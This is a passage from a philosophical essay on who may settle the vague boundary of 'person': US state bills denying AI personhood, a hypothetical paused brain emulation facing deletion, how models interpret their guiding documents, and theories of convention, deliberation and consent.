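These texts differ in what they claim to do. Utah's ban on granting personhood stops officials from choosing or changing a boundary to include AI. Its ban on recognising personhood also stops an official who believes that some AI is already a legal person from saying so in that role. Michele Reneau, a sponsor of the Tennessee bill, presents it as a report of what the law already means. In *Machines Are Tools. People Are Persons*, written as electmichele, she asks what Tennessee law means by "person" and says that her legislation "simply clarifies" the answer.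 But the legislators were choosing the answer unless it was already clear, in which case there was little to clarify.

The Ohio bill is the oddest case, because a legislature can't decide whether a system is sentient. Lawmakers can require courts to treat every AI as nonsentient, just as they can require banks to treat Sunday's deposits as Monday's, but this wouldn't change whether a system feels pain. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) describes the bill as an attempt to stop people from escaping blame by saying that the AI did it. Lawmakers could make owners liable for what their systems do without taking any view on what the systems experience.

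Even for legal purposes, the statutes may not settle the emulation's case. Idaho's section doesn't define "artificial intelligence", and a digital copy of part of a human brain is a borderline case of that too. The Ohio bill defines AI as software or a machine "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions". This would probably include the emulation, though someone could dispute whether a paused file is "capable" in this sense.

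The storage system would also be wrong to take its meaning of "person" from these laws. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), Liebman explains that on the dominant theory, a legal person is anything with legal rights or duties, and that the law already counts corporations, ships and municipalities as legal persons. An AI that read "do not destroy a person" in this sense might refuse to delete the last records of a shell company but still delete the emulation.

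Liebman argues that the Idaho and Utah laws conflict with the leading theories of legal personhood, and that this shows the concept to be indeterminate and political. The Utah bill's sponsor said it identified personhood with being human, yet corporations in the state remain legal persons. This indeterminacy differs from vagueness, because a corporation isn't a borderline legal person. People use the word "person" to argue about which things should have legal rights.

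The political choices are clearest where states have decided other hard cases differently from AI. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that the states that have denied personhood to AI have also adopted laws declaring embryos people. A legislator could defend both decisions, since embryos and AI systems differ in many ways, but she would have to give moral reasons, because the definition of "person" alone would not produce both results.

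When lawyers have asked courts to recognise animals as persons, judges have repeatedly said that legislatures should decide. Liebman, who runs a law school's animal justice programme, urges judges not to defer so readily. He thinks misinformation influenced the debates over these laws. In Idaho, for instance, the sponsor warned of trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. His criticism is a reason to improve the debates, but it doesn't show that judges have a stronger claim to decide. Legislatures at least answer to voters, although animals and emulations can't vote.

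### When the model is the interpreter

AI developers are in a similar position to the council that banned vehicles, because they write general documents that a model has to apply. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic explains that it uses words like "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense, whatever that turns out to be, and allows that ethics may be partly indeterminate. Where the constitution is unclear, Anthropic wants Claude to adopt the interpretation that makes the document most coherent, given the text, the company's explanations and its broader intentions.

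This resembles what Soames asks of judges. It works well when the purpose of a rule favours one reading, as it does in each of the two parks. But several precise definitions of "person" may fit everything Anthropic has written equally well. In that case Claude would be choosing a boundary, although its instructions describe the task as interpretation. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should similarly consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. Considering intent is less helpful when the person giving the instruction never thought about the case.

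*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He et al., 2025) borrows two methods from the law to make such decisions more uniform. One is to revise a rule when interpreters disagree about it, as agencies revise regulations. The other is to give the interpreter instructions on how to read rules, like the canons that guide judges. Both methods made a panel of interpreters more consistent on 5,000 scenarios drawn from users' conversations with chatbots.

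Consistency is valuable, and it would stop an operator from asking one instance after another until one agreed to delete a file. But an instruction to read "person" as "living human being" would make every model consistent and also decide the emulation's fate, possibly without anyone noticing that they had made a choice. Whoever writes the canons for an AI therefore needs the same authority as someone who decides cases directly.

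### Agreements that change what is permissible

People can sometimes settle a moral question by agreeing on an answer. In *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, Dougherty (2016) imagines a neighbourhood that has no norms about noisy parties. Noise is clearly permissible at eight in the evening and clearly impermissible at three in the morning. A party that stays noisy until 11.30 is a borderline case, and Dougherty assumes that this isn't just because people don't know whether it is permissible.

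Dougherty thinks such cases are a problem even for people who care about doing the right thing. The host of the party can't feel simply guilty or simply innocent, and her neighbours can't settle on resentment or acceptance. He compares their position to that of a driver who feels a bump in the road and wonders whether it was the neighbour's pet. A doctor's position can be worse. If a fetus is a borderline person and the woman has strong reasons for an abortion, it may be unsettled both whether the doctor is required to perform it and whether the doctor is permitted to.

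Now suppose the residents all agree that parties may be noisy until midnight but no later. Noise at 11.30 becomes clearly permissible. Each resident has given up a claim to quiet before midnight and taken on a duty to be quiet afterwards, without redefining "too late". Philosophers call the ability to change claims and duties in this way a normative power. Chang, in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, defines normative powers as capacities to create reasons by willing something or saying so. She finds it mysterious how anyone could have them, but people rely on them whenever they make a promise or lend a book.

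According to Dougherty, the residents can agree without a meeting. Jones might happen to end her party at midnight, Smith might copy her, and a pattern might develop. If the neighbours merely put up with it, nothing has changed morally. But if they all come to accept midnight parties, and everyone knows this, they have in effect agreed.

He sets limits on this. People who accept a convention because a dominant group has taught them to defer haven't validly given up their claims. A majority can't give up a minority's claims, though a minority may be bound if it accepts that majority votes should settle such questions. Silence can count as agreement only where objecting would have been easy.

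People can give up only their own claims, and this is the most important limit on the emulation. Dougherty applies it to abortion. Suppose it is unsettled whether ending a fetus's life is permissible because the fetus is a borderline person. A community can't make it permissible by agreement, because the reasons against it come from the fetus and nobody else can waive them. The community can agree not to punish anyone, which gives people more legal freedom but leaves the moral question unsettled.

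A community can still make morality stricter by agreement. If it promises to protect borderline persons, its members will clearly have a duty to do so. Dougherty is wary of this in the case of abortion, because women's freedom to choose matters more than settling the question.

The data centre's operators are in a similar position, with much less at stake. If they promise their customers that they will keep every paused emulation, that settles whether they should keep this one, because deleting it would break a promise on all four precisifications. But they can't make deletion clearly permissible by agreeing among themselves that such files don't count, even if every customer signs the agreement. At most, the customers would waive their own claims, such as a widow's claim to what is left of her husband's memories.

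So the operators can adopt the strict rule, "delete only what is determinately not a person", as a moral commitment, but they can adopt the permissive rule only as company policy. An AI that followed the permissive rule could correctly say that it had obeyed its instructions, but not that its operators had made the deletion right.

Some philosophers would give people more power than this. In *Moral powers and the moral community*, Cruft (2023) discusses Henry Richardson's view that the moral community can determine which actions are right where valid moral norms leave open what to do. Cruft thinks the view has attractions even for those who don't share Richardson's pragmatism. If it is correct, people could perhaps settle the emulation's case in favour of deletion. But the view assumes we know who belongs to the moral community, and whether the emulation belongs is very close to the question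 the community would be trying to answer.

### Deliberating with the people affected

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, offer a more practical account of who should decide. They argue that mathematical methods alone can't remove the vagueness in words like "safe", and that developers should deliberate with the people whom a system affects. They match each of three theories of vagueness to a standard for making decisions and to a way of learning from people:

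| Theory of vagueness | Standard | What developers learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | Metanormativism: there is a best option, though we may not know enough to identify it | Preference learning, which infers what people want from their behaviour |
| Ontic incomparabilism | Value pluralism: no single scheme can rank everyone's values | Refusal, when people reject a system altogether |
| Semantic indeterminism | Fuzziness: different communities draw lines in different places | Equitable outcomes, measured by tests for bias between groups |

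Dobbe and colleagues think each of these is only a partial response. Preference learning fails where behaviour is hard or intrusive to observe. Refusal doesn't settle what to build instead, and tests for bias leave open what "fair" should mean.

The pairings are less convincing as descriptions of the theories. Dobbe and colleagues write that for an epistemicist, more information may help to reveal the boundary. This description fits Kerr and Scharp better than Williamson, who denies that humans could find the boundary. Even if it were knowable, preference learning would be a strange way to look for it, because an AI that watched engineers delete thousands of old files would learn that they prefer to free up disk space, not whether a paused emulation is a person.

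The link to metanormativism is also weak. Dobbe and colleagues, citing MacAskill's work as an example, say the approach requires that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equal. But MacAskill and colleagues, who defend expected choiceworthiness, allow that some moral theories may not be comparable. Being unsure which moral theory is correct also doesn't commit anyone to the view that words have sharp boundaries.

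The other two descriptions have similar problems. Dobbe and colleagues illustrate semantic indeterminism with Persians and Romans who confidently use different cutoffs for "heap". If each people had an exact cutoff, neither people's word would be vague. Supervaluationists want to explain why a single community has no exact cutoff. They would also accept a claim that Dobbe and colleagues attribute to ontic incomparabilism, that even someone who knew everything about the universe would have no reason to put the boundary at one grain rather than the next.

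Dobbe and colleagues also link vagueness to incomparability, using Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal. The choice between the two charities may be like this. The emulation's case isn't, because however we make "person" precise, it is clear whether keeping or deleting the file is better. The distinction affects who may decide. As Dougherty notes, Chang thinks that an arbitrary stipulation can settle a borderline case but not a choice between options on a par, though Constantinescu and Williams dispute this. On Chang's view, an engineer could stipulate what "person" means in the storage rule, but not how much art matters compared with relieving suffering.

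The case for deliberation doesn't depend on the table, so these objections don't defeat it. Dobbe and colleagues point out that technical choices can settle a moral question before anyone has discussed it. Suppose the storage system records only the size, age and owner of each file. It can't distinguish an emulation from a video of the same size, so no engineer will ever be asked whether a file might be a person. Choosing what a system represents therefore partly determines who can raise an objection.

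Dobbe and colleagues recommend that developers settle in advance anything unclear that would stop the system from working, and leave other unclear matters for the people affected to judge. Once the system is running, those people need "exit", the ability to stop using it without being punished, and "voice", the ability to propose changes and expect someone to consider them. Dobbe and colleagues also recommend that developers keep open the option of not building the system if people continue to object.

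Deliberation gives a decision about the rule more authority than an engineer's hurried answer. It also spreads the responsibility among people who have heard each other's reasons. But Dougherty's limit still applies, so they can't give up somebody else's claim, however many of them take part.

### If the emulation has a say

If the file is a person, it has more at stake than anyone else, but it can't take part in the decision. Dobbe and colleagues briefly mention animals and "cybernetic" agents among those a system may affect without counting them as users, but exit and voice are of little use to a paused file, which can't leave the data centre or object to anything.

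The operators could run the emulation and ask it, which is an advantage over the case of a fetus, which nobody can consult. Suppose they explain the situation and it says they may delete it. It is now running but incomplete, so it is a person on the activity and capacity precisifications and not on the other two. If we treat these as four ways of settling who has moral claims, then on each of them the emulation either has no claim against deletion or had one and gave it up. Its consent could therefore make deletion clearly permissible even though it remains unsettled whether it is a person.

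A refusal would settle less. On the activity and capacity precisifications, deleting the emulation against its will would be a terrible wrong. On the other two, the refusal would be only a program's output, and deletion would be as permissible as before. The operators could still decide to respect the emulation's answer, and if they promised to do so before running it, that promise would bind them on every precisification.

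But consent is valid only if whoever gives it is competent. Doctors would hesitate to accept a life-or-death decision from a patient whose memory and conversation were as limited as the emulation's, and many people think that even a competent patient's consent doesn't make it permissible for others to kill her. If the emulation's consent isn't valid, the argument fails on the two precisifications where consent was necessary.

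Somebody else could then speak for the emulation, as guardians do for children and for patients who can't decide for themselves. A guardian could argue for keeping the file and insist that the engineer explain her choice, but would have no more right than the operators to give up the emulation's claim to survive. It also matters who appoints the guardian. Dougherty suggests that people trust a coin toss more than an arbitrary choice because they can see that the coin wasn't biased, and that doubts about bias are strongest when the person choosing has something to gain. The operators gain 10 units if the file is deleted, so a guardian they had picked and paid would struggle to convince anyone that the decision was impartial.
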